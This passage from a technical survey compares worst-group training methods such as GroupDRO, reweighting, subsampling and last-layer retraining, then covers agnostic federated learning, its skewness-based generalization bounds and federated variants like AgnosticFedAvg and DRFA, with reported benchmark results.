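GroupDRO and upweighting, a simpler method that samples every group equally often, both give small groups far more weight than ERM does. Sagawa and colleagues compared the three methods over a range of ℓ2 penalties and stopped each run at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for upweighting and 91.4% for GroupDRO. On CelebA, it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%, respectively.

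These results suggest that balancing the groups accounts for most of the improvement. GroupDRO's remaining lead on Waterbirds may come from the group adjustment, which was available only to GroupDRO. Without this adjustment, GroupDRO scored 84.6% and 86.0% in the earlier runs, below upweighting's 88.0%, although those runs had less tuning.

On MultiNLI, by contrast, upweighting reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while GroupDRO reached 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

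### Why larger models can do worse on small groups

According to the zero-loss argument, the problem is generalization, but the argument does not explain why models generalize so badly on small groups. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose that large models memorize the training examples from these groups. Their experiments use reweighting by inverse group size, not GroupDRO.

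One experiment on CelebA varied the width of a small ResNet from 1 to 96. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data and reached 74.4% worst-group test accuracy. Networks wide enough to fit all of it fell below 40%, even though their average accuracy was higher. Another experiment, on Waterbirds, trained logistic regression on random combinations of image features. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with 90 of these combinations as features. Models with enough features to fit every training image reached 57.6% at best.

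One explanation is that training favors models that memorize as few examples as possible. In Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has to memorize the 240 images where the background is misleading, while a model that relies on the bird has to memorize every image in which it cannot recognize the bird. If there are more than 240 such images among the 4,795, relying on the background takes less memorization. Upweighting the 240 images does not change how many images either model has to memorize.

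This is a simplification, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues prove a version of it for linear classifiers with added noise features, which the model can use to memorize individual points. The squared size of the parameters grows with the number of memorized points, and training favors small parameters. In one setting, where at least 2,000 of every 2,001 points follow the spurious correlation, a classifier with enough noise features gets at most a third of the worst group right, while a reweighted classifier without noise features can get more than three quarters right.

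Simulations support the explanation. Larger models did worse on small groups only if the spurious feature was informative enough and the majority groups large enough. Larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were equal in size or when noise replaced the spurious feature.

The explanation also suggests discarding data as a remedy. Cutting every Waterbirds group to 56 images leaves 224, and the background is misleading in half of them. A model that relies on the background must now memorize 112 images, while one that relies on the bird and fails to recognize 5% of birds must memorize about 11. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy. The best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the data, reached 74.4%. Their average accuracies were almost the same, at 88.9% and 88.7%. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve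 Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for support vector machines: balancing the groups by discarding data lowers worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

### When the weights stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) goes further than the zero-loss argument by proving that in some models ERM and GroupDRO reach the same solution, because the weights affect only the path training takes.

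A linear model with two parameters and squared loss can fit a single training example with input (1, 2) and label 5 in many ways, including with parameters (5, 0) or (1, 2). But the gradient is always a multiple of the input, so training that starts at (0, 0) can move only along the line through (1, 2). It ends at (1, 2) whatever weight the example has, because the weight changes only the length of each step. With more examples, training that starts from zero can reach only linear combinations of their inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels.

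Zhai and colleagues prove that training reaches this model if the step size is small enough and the weights on the training examples converge to positive values. They tested the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and one "1", using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and GroupDRO all converged to the same parameters.

When a linear classifier is trained with the logistic loss, its parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. The max-margin classifier depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Removing examples can change it, so subsampling can work where reweighting fails.

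A weak ℓ2 penalty makes little difference. For very wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues show that if the penalized model still gets its training loss below ε, its outputs differ from the ERM model's by order √ε. In the six-digit experiment, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1 but different solutions with a penalty of 10, which also kept the training loss from reaching zero. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that regularization has to be strong enough to lower training accuracy.

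The title of Zhai and colleagues' paper overstates what their theorems prove. Their neural network results apply to extremely wide networks that behave almost like linear models, and all their results without a penalty assume no early stopping. A pretrained ResNet50 of ordinary width does not meet these conditions, so GroupDRO's lead on Waterbirds without extra regularization does not contradict the theorems. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping lets methods like GroupDRO beat ERM on some tasks, though they call these tasks easy.

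They also suggest that more data, a better pretrained model or a different loss function can change the solution that training reaches. If the loss falls polynomially as the model grows more confident, instead of exponentially as the logistic loss does, the final direction of a linear classifier does depend on the weights.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on the worst group may still have learned the right features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an ERM model on images built like Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but with the same kinds of birds on a plain gray background, its accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 93.7%. A second model, trained without any images from the small groups, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary images and 94%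 on gray ones. Both models could recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, has two stages:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns features into a prediction, and train a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group.

The second stage is a logistic regression and takes minutes. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for Sagawa and colleagues' GroupDRO models.

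The comparison is not quite even, because Kirichenko and colleagues trained the new last layer on validation data, while GroupDRO used those data only to choose settings. They report that reusing training data for the last layer works significantly worse. Memorization would explain this, since a network that has memorized the small groups can already separate their training images by features that don't help with new images.

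*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) applies the same retraining to GroupDRO models. On Waterbirds, training a new last layer raised ERM from 68.8% to 91.1%, while GroupDRO went from 90.6% to 90%. Results on the other datasets were similar. GroupDRO's advantage there comes mainly from how its last layer weights the features, which are no better than ERM's.

Retraining the last layer does not always work. Kirichenko and colleagues also built images with a simple digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a new last layer could not recover good accuracy from the photographs. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. They retrained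 a classifier on selected features from all layers, and worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several benchmarks.

### Balancing or the minimax objective?

If a balanced last layer can nearly match GroupDRO, the minimax objective may matter less than the balance between groups. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared GroupDRO with two ways of balancing groups in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). Reweighting draws every group equally often, and subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times and selected the best by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

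| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| GroupDRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

GroupDRO has the best average over the four datasets, 80.5% against 78.8% for subsampling, but this lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and GroupDRO 81.3%, and the differences between GroupDRO and the balancing methods are not statistically significant. Subsampling is also about seven times faster per epoch.

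ERM does far better in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison than in Sagawa and colleagues', where it scored 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Both teams selected models by worst-group validation accuracy, but Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes. Some of GroupDRO's apparent advantage over ERM therefore came from less thorough tuning of ERM.

Idrissi and colleagues also measured how much each method depends on regularization. When they allowed only weak ℓ2 penalties and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy averaged over the datasets fell by 10.3 points for GroupDRO and 12 points for reweighting, but only 1.5 points for subsampling. The theory for linear models predicts this difference.

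Small gaps in worst-group accuracy deserve caution because the measure can be noisy. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of prompts for language models, found that the group with the lowest accuracy on CivilComments remained the lowest in fewer than half of the random resamples of the test data. GroupDRO's two-point deficit on that dataset therefore means little. On MultiNLI, the same group came last in about nine out of ten resamples, and GroupDRO's lead over the balancing methods is more than eight points. Sagawa and colleagues had found an even larger lead.

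MultiNLI is thus the best evidence that the minimax objective helps beyond balancing the groups. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the dataset's spurious correlation is too mild to justify weighting the groups equally. Only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, but they make up three of the six groups, so balancing gives them half the total weight. Even a model that ignored negation would have to learn the rest of the task, and balancing reduces the effective amount of data for learning it. GroupDRO can instead give the negation groups only as much weight as their losses require. This explanation is a conjecture that a single dataset cannot establish.

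On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, most of GroupDRO's gain seems to come from balancing the groups while preventing the model from memorizing them. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) also uses the KL penalty on group weights, which is a compromise between GroupDRO and plain balancing.

### Choosing the settings with few minority examples

All these methods depend on validation data with group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for GroupDRO, 10.4 for subsampling and 15.6 for ERM.

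The group labels need not be exact. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with a strong ℓ2 penalty, but replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. With the resulting 64 groups, GroupDRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

A shortage of examples is harder to overcome. The Waterbirds validation set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier on a set as skewed as the training data. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested that situation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. For most of their datasets, they used 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images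 in each minority group. Validation accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They conclude that with so few examples, validation data is unreliable for choosing models and settings.

In Delzer and Bender's tests, methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than GroupDRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent of these methods. It alters training images until the model's prediction changes. A person, or in these experiments a second model, then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label, which gives more examples to groups that had almost none. Delzer and Bender used GroupDRO only to correct models already trained with ERM, so their results may not apply to GroupDRO used from the start.

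## Agnostic federated learning

GroupDRO requires a group label for every training example. In federated learning each example already has a label of this kind, because a known client holds it. Ordinary federated training ignores these labels and minimizes the average loss over all the clients' examples. Its target is therefore the pooled distribution

U = (n₁/n)D₁ + (n₂/n)D₂ + … + (n_m/n)D_m,

where D_k is the distribution of client k's data, n_k is the number of examples from that client, and n is the total.

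Mohri and colleagues question whether U should be the target. A client's weight in U depends on how many examples it contributed, not on how much its owner will use the model. A model with low risk on U may still do poorly for a single client, since each client will use it on its own D_k. The problem can be harder for cloud services, because some customers have no training data or will not share it.

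Agnostic federated learning treats the target distribution as an unknown mixture of the clients' distributions and trains for the worst such mixture. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also models the target as a mixture with unknown weights, which may differ from the clients' shares of the data.

### The agnostic loss

Let R_k(θ) be the risk on D_k of a model with parameters θ. The *agnostic loss* of the model is

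R_Λ(θ) = max over λ in Λ of [ λ₁R₁(θ) + λ₂R₂(θ) + … + λ_mR_m(θ) ],

where Λ is a set of mixture weights that the designer chooses before training. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) looks for the model with the lowest agnostic loss.

If Λ contains all possible mixture weights, this is the GroupDRO objective with clients as groups, and the maximum is again the loss of a single client. Zhang and colleagues motivate GroupDRO with the example of federated clients, and Zhang, Zhan and colleagues list both methods as applications of multi-distribution learning.

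A smaller Λ makes the objective less conservative. Suppose a company knows that expensive phones make up between 10% and 40% of the phones in use, and its model has a risk of 0.2 on expensive phones and 0.6 on the others. The agnostic loss is 0.6 over all mixtures, but only 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56 over mixtures in that range. With a smaller Λ, however, the model may do badly on a client that has little weight in every mixture in Λ.

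AFL also usually groups examples differently from GroupDRO. Sagawa and colleagues define groups by label and attribute, so examples with a misleading background form their own groups. AFL's groups are usually clients, whose data normally mix such examples with ordinary ones. AFL therefore protects a minority only to the extent that it is concentrated in some clients. If 1% of the patients at every hospital have an unusual form of a disease, they make up 1% of every mixture of hospitals, and no choice of λ gives them more weight.

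A device's domain is often known. GroupDRO models do not use the group label at test time, but Mohri and colleagues allow the model to take the domain as an input. They also suggest that a client could average the shared model's predictions with those of a model trained on its own data.

### Pooled training with unlimited data

Pooled training can do poorly on some clients however much data it has. Mohri and colleagues prove this with an example that has one possible input and two labels, 0 and 1. The label is always 1 in the first client's distribution, D₁, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the second's, D₂. Both clients contribute the same number of examples. Because there is only one input, a model is a single number, the probability p that it gives to label 1.

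In the pooled data, three quarters of the labels are 1. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability matches the true frequency, so pooled training gives p = 3/4. The loss of this prediction is log(4/3), or about 0.288, on D₁ and ½ log 4 + ½ log(4/3) = log(4/√3), or about 0.837, on D₂.

On D₂, no model can have a loss below log 2, or about 0.693, and only p = 1/2 reaches it. That model's loss on D₁ is also log 2, so it has the lowest possible agnostic loss. The difference between the two worst-case losses is

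log(4/√3) − log 2 = log(2/√3) ≈ 0.144.

| Training | p | Loss on D₁ | Loss on D₂ | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.562 |
| Agnostic | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The calculation uses the distributions themselves rather than samples, so more data would not close the gap. The gap also grows when the clients contribute unequal amounts of data. If D₂ supplies only 1% of the examples, pooled training gives label 0 a probability of 0.005, and its loss on D₂ is about 2.65, nearly 2 above the optimum.

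The example shows that the two objectives can differ, but it doesn't make a good case for the agnostic one. Any model is right half the time on D₂, so AFL improves only how accurately the probabilities express the uncertainty there. In exchange, it loses everything it could have learned about D₁, where p = 3/4 always led to the correct label. Because D₂ is noisy and its loss cannot go lower, AFL produces the same model as training on D₂ alone.

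### Skewness and the effective sample size

With finite data, a mixture that gives a small client a large weight relies heavily on few examples. Mohri and colleagues measure this by the *skewness* of the weights,

s(λ) = 1 + Σ_k (λ_k − n_k/n)² / (n_k/n).

The sum is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence of the weights λ from the clients' shares of the data. It is zero when the weights equal those shares, so the pooled mixture has skewness 1. Equivalently, s(λ) = n Σ_k λ_k²/n_k.

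The second form shows why this is the right quantity. In the mixture, each example from client k has weight λ_k/n_k. If individual losses have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² Σ_k λ_k²/n_k = σ² s(λ)/n. An ordinary average of n/s(λ) examples would have the same variance, so n/s(λ) is the effective sample size.

One of their experiments uses Adult, a census dataset with 32,561 people in the training set, of whom 413 have a doctorate. Treating people with and without a doctorate as two domains gives these values:

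| Weight on doctorate holders | Skewness | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (their share of the data) | 1.0 | 32,561 |
| 10% | 1.6 | about 20,200 |
| 50% | 20 | about 1,630 |
| 100% | 79 | 413 |

Putting all the weight on the doctorate holders gives a skewness of 32,561/413, or about 79, and reduces the effective sample to those 413 people. Multiplying their original weight by eight, to 10%, leaves an effective sample only about 38% smaller than the full 32,561.

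The generalization bound contains the same quantity. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model and every λ in Λ,

risk on the mixture ≤ training loss on the mixture + 2C(λ) + Mε + M √( s(λ) log(N_ε/δ) / (2n) ).

M is the largest possible loss. C(λ) is a Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available models can fit random noise, and N_ε is the number of points needed to approximate every λ in Λ to within ε. The last term grows with the square root of the skewness. In the Adult data, moving all the weight to doctorate holders makes this term about nine times as large. C(λ) has an upper bound that grows at the same rate. In the conference version, Mohri and colleagues add that the skewness also appears in a lower bound, so a better proof could not remove it.

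When all the weight is on domain k, √(s(λ)/n) equals 1/√n_k. The term C/√n_g that Sagawa and colleagues add to each group's training loss in GroupDRO shrinks at the same rate as the group grows.

Zhang and colleagues object that the resulting guarantee depends on the smallest sample and is the same for every distribution. The criticism is fair for the worst case over all mixtures, where the smallest client determines the largest skewness. But for a particular mixture λ, the bound tightens as λ gets closer to the clients' shares of the data.

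The theory also covers test distributions outside the set of mixtures. If the test distribution is at ℓ₁ distance a from the nearest mixture in Λ, the bound rises by at most aM, where M is the largest possible loss. For a = 0.05, the increase is at most 5% of M. But the ℓ₁ distance can be as high as 2, and it may well be close to that for images from a new hospital's scanner, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

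### Fixed datasets and noisy labels

Clients usually hold a fixed amount of data, so a learner cannot collect more where it needs it. This removes much of the reduction in examples that multi-distribution learning could otherwise achieve. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao point out in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) that learning from m datasets collected in advance takes on the order of md/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension. Learning a separate classifier for each client would take about as many.

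Noisy labels can also increase the number of examples needed. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies the case in which one classifier is best for every distribution but a quarter of the labels are wrong. For a single distribution, about d/ε examples are enough. For m distributions, the learner needs at least on the order of d/ε + m × min(1/ε², d/ε), even if it may choose where to sample and return a different classifier for each distribution. With d = 1,000, m = 50 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 100,000 and the second is 500,000. The second term comes from checking that the classifier is good enough on each distribution, because telling an error rate of 25% from one of 26% takes on the order of 1/ε² examples.

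### Limiting how far the weights can move

Since high skewness makes the training loss unreliable, one remedy is to keep the weights near the clients' shares of the data. Mohri and colleagues first restrict Λ to mixtures whose skewness is at most some value r, and then turn the restriction into a penalty:

min over θ of max over λ of [ training loss on the mixture + γ‖θ‖ − μ χ²(λ) ].

The term γ‖θ‖ keeps the model simple. The term χ²(λ) equals s(λ) − 1 and enters with a minus sign, so skewed weights lower the value being maximized. A large μ brings the objective close to pooled training, and μ = 0 gives the plain agnostic loss.

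For a fixed model, calculus gives the best weights directly. If none of them would be negative, and Λ contains all mixtures, they are

λ_k = (n_k/n) × [ 1 + (L_k − L̄)/(2μ) ],

where L_k is the training loss on client k and L̄ is the pooled training loss. A client's weight exceeds its share of the data if its loss is above average, and the excess is proportional to that share. Suppose the loss in the Adult data is 0.2 higher for doctorate holders than for everyone else. With μ = 0.01, their weight rises from 1.3% to about 14%, which leaves an effective sample of about 14,500. With μ = 0.001, they get all the weight.

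The conference version adds the χ² term instead of subtracting it. This follows the generalization bound more literally, because the bound adds a larger allowance for error to more skewed mixtures. The maximum then falls on a single client again, and the objective becomes the largest value of L_k + μ(n/n_k − 1). In the Adult data, this adds about 78μ to the doctorate holders' loss and about 0.01μ to the others'. Adding the term therefore pushes weight toward small clients, as Sagawa and colleagues' group adjustment does. Only subtracting it holds weight back from small clients and limits how far the weights can move.

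The two versions reflect different views of how to weight a small client with a high training loss. One view is that it should get more weight because its true risk may be even higher, and the other is that it should get less because its training loss is a noisy estimate of that risk. Mohri and colleagues do not compare the two versions in their experiments, and they leave the term out of their analysis of the training algorithm.

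When a designer knows something about which mixtures are likely, Mohri and colleagues suggest adding the logarithm of a prior probability for λ to the loss, so that improbable mixtures count for less.

### Grouping clients into domains

The number of clients matters as well as their size. If a million examples come from 10,000 phones with 100 examples each, putting full weight on one phone gives a skewness of 10,000 and an effective sample size of 100. N_ε can also grow exponentially with the number of clients, in which case log N_ε grows roughly linearly.

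Mohri and colleagues therefore advise against treating every client as its own domain when there are many clients. They recommend domains that are fairly uniform and have plenty of data. If the 10,000 phones form ten equal clusters, the largest skewness is 10 and the smallest effective sample is 100,000. An algorithm could cluster clients by the similarity of their data, or people could define the domains from prior knowledge. For a phone keyboard, Mohri and colleagues suggest using the user's native language or the app the user is typing in.

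The drawback of clustering is that it protects individual phones less. A phone with unusual data is now one of a thousand in its cluster, so a high loss on that phone alone no longer increases its weight in the objective. The choice of domains therefore determines which phones the method protects, much as the choice of groups determines who is protected in GroupDRO.

### Stochastic-AFL

Mohri and colleagues train the model with an algorithm they call Stochastic-AFL. It treats the objective as a game in which one player chooses the model to lower the loss and the other chooses the weights to raise it. Each step has three parts:

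1. Estimate the gradient of the weighted loss with respect to the model parameters θ, and its gradient with respect to the weights λ.
2. Move θ a small step against its gradient. If θ leaves the allowed set, replace it with the nearest point in the set.
3. Move λ a small step along its gradient, and replace the result with the nearest point in Λ.

After the last step, the algorithm returns the average of all the values of θ that it has passed through.

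The gradient with respect to λ_k is the loss on domain k. Suppose two domains have weights (0.5, 0.5) and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 1. Adding the losses to the weights gives (0.7, 1.5), and subtracting 0.6 from each gives the nearest valid weights, (0.1, 0.9). A second step at the same losses gives (0.3, 1.9). Subtracting 0.6 from each would now give (−0.3, 1.3), which includes a negative weight, so the projection returns (0, 1). Unlike the exponentiated update in GroupDRO, this update can set a weight to exactly zero. The weight can still recover, because if the two losses then swapped, the next step would give (0.4, 0.6).

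For convex losses, the agnostic training loss of the averaged model exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

3B_θ √( (σ_θ² + G_θ²)/T ) + 3B_λ √( (σ_λ² + G_λ²)/T )

in expectation after T steps. B limits the size of the parameters or weights, G the size of the corresponding gradient, and σ² is the variance of its estimate. Like GroupDRO's, the bound shrinks as O(1/√T).

To estimate the gradient for λ, the algorithm picks one of the m domains uniformly at random and multiplies the loss on one example from it by m. As in Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm, this makes the estimate noisy. Its variance can be as high as m²M², so the number of steps needed can grow with m². Drawing an example from every domain reduces the variance by a factor of m, and this also works for GroupDRO.

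The *PerDomain* estimator of the model's gradient draws one example from each of the m domains and weights their gradients by λ, so it computes m gradients per step. The *Weighted* estimator picks a single domain k with probability λ_k and computes one gradient, on an example from that domain. Both estimators are correct on average.

With ten domains, PerDomain computes ten gradients, one per domain, so a fair comparison gives the Weighted estimator ten draws. In this example, the gradient's variance is 1 within each domain and, when the weights are equal, 0.5 between domains. With equal weights, PerDomain has a variance of 0.1 and Weighted 0.15, because Weighted can over- or underrepresent a domain by chance. With all the weight on one domain, PerDomain has a variance of 1, since it multiplies nine of its ten gradients by zero. Weighted takes all ten draws from that domain and has a variance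 of 0.1. Mohri and colleagues recommend PerDomain when there are few domains and use it in all their experiments.

### Good-intent fairness

The domains can also be social categories, such as genders or races. Mohri and colleagues call a training method *good-intent fair* if it seeks to minimize the largest loss on any category. In the conference version, they relate this to Rawls's max-min principle, which they describe as giving every category the same test loss. But minimizing the largest loss does not generally make the losses equal, because a category that is harder to predict can still have a higher loss than the others under the best model.

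The definition addresses bias from the training procedure. For example, an image classifier trained mostly on pictures of people of one race may do badly on people of other races, and giving those groups more weight can help. The definition does not address bias already in the data. Mohri and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts salaries from records in which women earn less than men with the same education. A model with a low loss on women's records would predict the lower salaries accurately, so it could satisfy the definition while reproducing the discrimination.

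The paper also states that the method does not make other categories worse off unless this helps the worst one. The objective alone does not ensure this, because it ranks two models with the same largest loss equally, even if one is better for every other category.

### Three experiments

Mohri and colleagues compared AFL with pooled training on three datasets. In each case Λ contained all possible mixtures.

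| Dataset | Domains | Measure | Worst domain, pooled / AFL | All test data, pooled / AFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | accuracy | 69.6% / 71.5% | 82.1% / 80.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | accuracy | 71.2% / 74.5% | 81.8% / 82.3% |
| Language modeling | 2 | perplexity (lower is better) | 97.0 / 86.3 | 68.2 / 80.0 |

In the Adult experiment, a logistic regression model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Doctorate holders were the harder domain. A model trained only on them was 73.6% accurate on that group, and AFL closed about half the accuracy gap between pooled training and this model. The doctorate-only model was 53.1% accurate on everyone else.

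AFL gained 1.9 points of accuracy for doctorate holders but lost 2.0 points for people without a doctorate, who are 99% of the data. Among 10,000 people in the same proportions, it would classify about two more doctorate holders correctly and about 200 fewer of the others. The value of this trade-off depends on whether the model will be used on a population with many more doctorate holders. The gain is also uncertain. The results are averages over 50 training runs, but repeating the training does not enlarge the test set. Even with 413 people, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, though testing both models on the same people makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

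Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The experiment used the three that a simple classifier found hardest: shirts, pullovers, and T-shirts and tops. Each category was its own domain, so changing the mixture weights changed the label proportions. Compared with pooled training, AFL raised accuracy on shirts by 3.3 points but lowered it by 1.3 points on T-shirts and tops and by 0.2 on pullovers. In this case, protecting the worst domain also raised average accuracy slightly. Accuracy on shirts varied widely between runs, by 7.8 points for pooled training and 6.0 for AFL. If these figures are standard deviations over the 50 runs, the improvement is about 2.4 standard errors, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence.

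The third experiment simulated a phone keyboard used for both chat and longer writing. It combined about 300,000 sentences of film dialogue with about 50,000 longer sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of written text. The model was a two-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, so the convergence theorem did not apply. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. A model that always gave equal probability to 80 words, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 80.

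Pooled training performed worst on written text. AFL lowered perplexity on that domain to 86.3, close to the 84.0 of a model trained on written text alone, but raised perplexity on dialogue from 62.5 to 78.5. Cross-entropy loss fell by 0.12 on written text and rose by about twice as much, 0.23, on dialogue.

All three experiments support the main claim that AFL improves performance on the worst domain. They provide little evidence about federated learning at its usual scale, because they have only two or three domains, defined by education, type of clothing and type of text. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* and also call the objective rigid, since it considers only the worst-performing device or group. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, which adapts the method to training on many phones, describes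 the original algorithm as one for settings with few clients.

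## Worst-client training across many devices

Stochastic-AFL needs losses and gradients from the clients at every training step. This is feasible with a few hospitals on a fast network but not with thousands of phones.

Bandwidth is one obstacle, because every training step requires an exchange between the server and clients. According to *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, a direct implementation would take a few hundred thousand rounds. Federated averaging needs far fewer because each client takes many training steps between exchanges, but the server can then update the weights only at the end of a round.

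The client weights depend on current losses, but few phones take part in any round. If 50 of 10,000 phones report their loss in each round, a phone reports once every 200 rounds on average, so its latest reported loss usually comes from a much older model. The server also often does not know how likely each phone is to take part, according to *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025). Each phone holds only a few hundred examples, so putting all the weight on one phone leaves a tiny effective sample.

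### Agnostic Federated Averaging

The Google researchers who developed Agnostic Federated Averaging (AgnosticFedAvg) give weights to a few domains instead of to individual phones, as Mohri and colleagues recommend. A phone can hold data from several domains, such as email and chat, or belong to a single one, such as a country. Each round has four parts:

1. The server picks clients at random. It sends each one the model and a number for every domain: the domain's weight λ_i divided by its average number of examples in recent rounds.
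2. Each client measures the loss of this model on its examples from each domain and counts them. It then trains on its own data, weighting every example by its domain's number.
3. The client returns its new model, the total weight of its examples, and the losses and counts.
4. The server averages the models in proportion to those total weights. It then updates the domain weights with GroupDRO's exponential rule, using each domain's average loss.

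Suppose recent rounds had 9,000 examples from one domain and 1,000 from another, and both domains have λ = 0.5. Each example from the smaller domain then counts nine times as much as one from the larger domain.

Clients measure their losses using the model they have just received, so this takes no extra exchange. With three domains, a phone exchanges 12 numbers per round in addition to downloading and uploading the model. The method also works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only sums over clients to the server. The server can compute the average loss in Argentina without access to any phone's loss or country.

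The researchers give no convergence theorem for the algorithm. They tested it on two language-modeling tasks. One was a simulation with 342,000 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow. The other was a live experiment with Google's Spanish phone keyboard, involving about 1.5 million phones over 3,000 rounds. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

| Domain | Ordinary federated averaging | Training on the hardest domain only | AgnosticFedAvg |
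|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, answers (hardest) | 53.1 | 52.9 | 51.9 |
| Stack Overflow, questions | 43.4 | 64.2 | 52.7 |
| Keyboard, Argentina (hardest) | 56.0 | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| Keyboard, several Latin American countries | 50.5 | 62.2 | 60.6 |
| Keyboard, United States | 44.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

The researchers emphasize that AgnosticFedAvg has the lowest perplexity on the domain that was hardest under ordinary training. It beats training on that domain alone, so data from the other domains must help. But the objective is to minimize the highest loss on any domain, and by that measure the results are poor. On Stack Overflow, the highest perplexity falls only from 53.1 to 52.7, which is about the size of the variation between runs. On the keyboard data, the highest perplexity rises from 56.0 to 60.6 because the Latin American domain becomes the worst. The lowest word accuracy, which is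 for the United States under both methods, also falls from 10.5% to 9.6%.

At the minimax optimum, all domains with positive weight are tied for the highest loss. Argentina's loss ended well below the Latin American loss, and the perplexities outside Argentina are close to those from training on Argentina alone. Argentina probably still had most of the weight when training stopped, long after it had stopped being the worst domain.

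AgnosticFedAvg did better in a simulation that used characters handwritten by 500 high-school students and 2,900 census workers. It raised accuracy from 82.6% to 85.7% for the students and lowered it from 86.3% to 84.9% for the census workers, so the lower of the two accuracies rose by 2.3 points.

AgnosticFedAvg is the only federated method described here with a reported test on people's own phones. The researchers present the test as an experiment, not as a permanent change to the keyboard.

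### Sampling clients by their weight

Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging*, keep a separate weight for each of N clients. Their algorithm, DRFA, lets clients take τ local steps per round:

1. The server draws m clients with probabilities λ and picks a random step number t′ between 1 and τ.
2. Each client takes τ training steps and returns two models, its final one and the one it had at step t′.
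3. The server averages the final models into the next global model and averages the step-t′ models separately.
4. The server sends this second average to m clients drawn uniformly, who return its loss on a small batch of their data. The server multiplies each loss by N/m and by τ, and moves λ in that direction.

Because clients with large weights take part more often, the server can average the participating clients' models equally. AFL would update λ after each of the τ steps, using the loss at that step. In DRFA the server never receives all of these losses, so it makes one update using τ times the loss at a random step t′. This update is correct on average but noisier.

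The server sends or receives about 4m copies of the model in each round, twice as many as federated averaging with m clients. It must also match each loss to the client that reported it.

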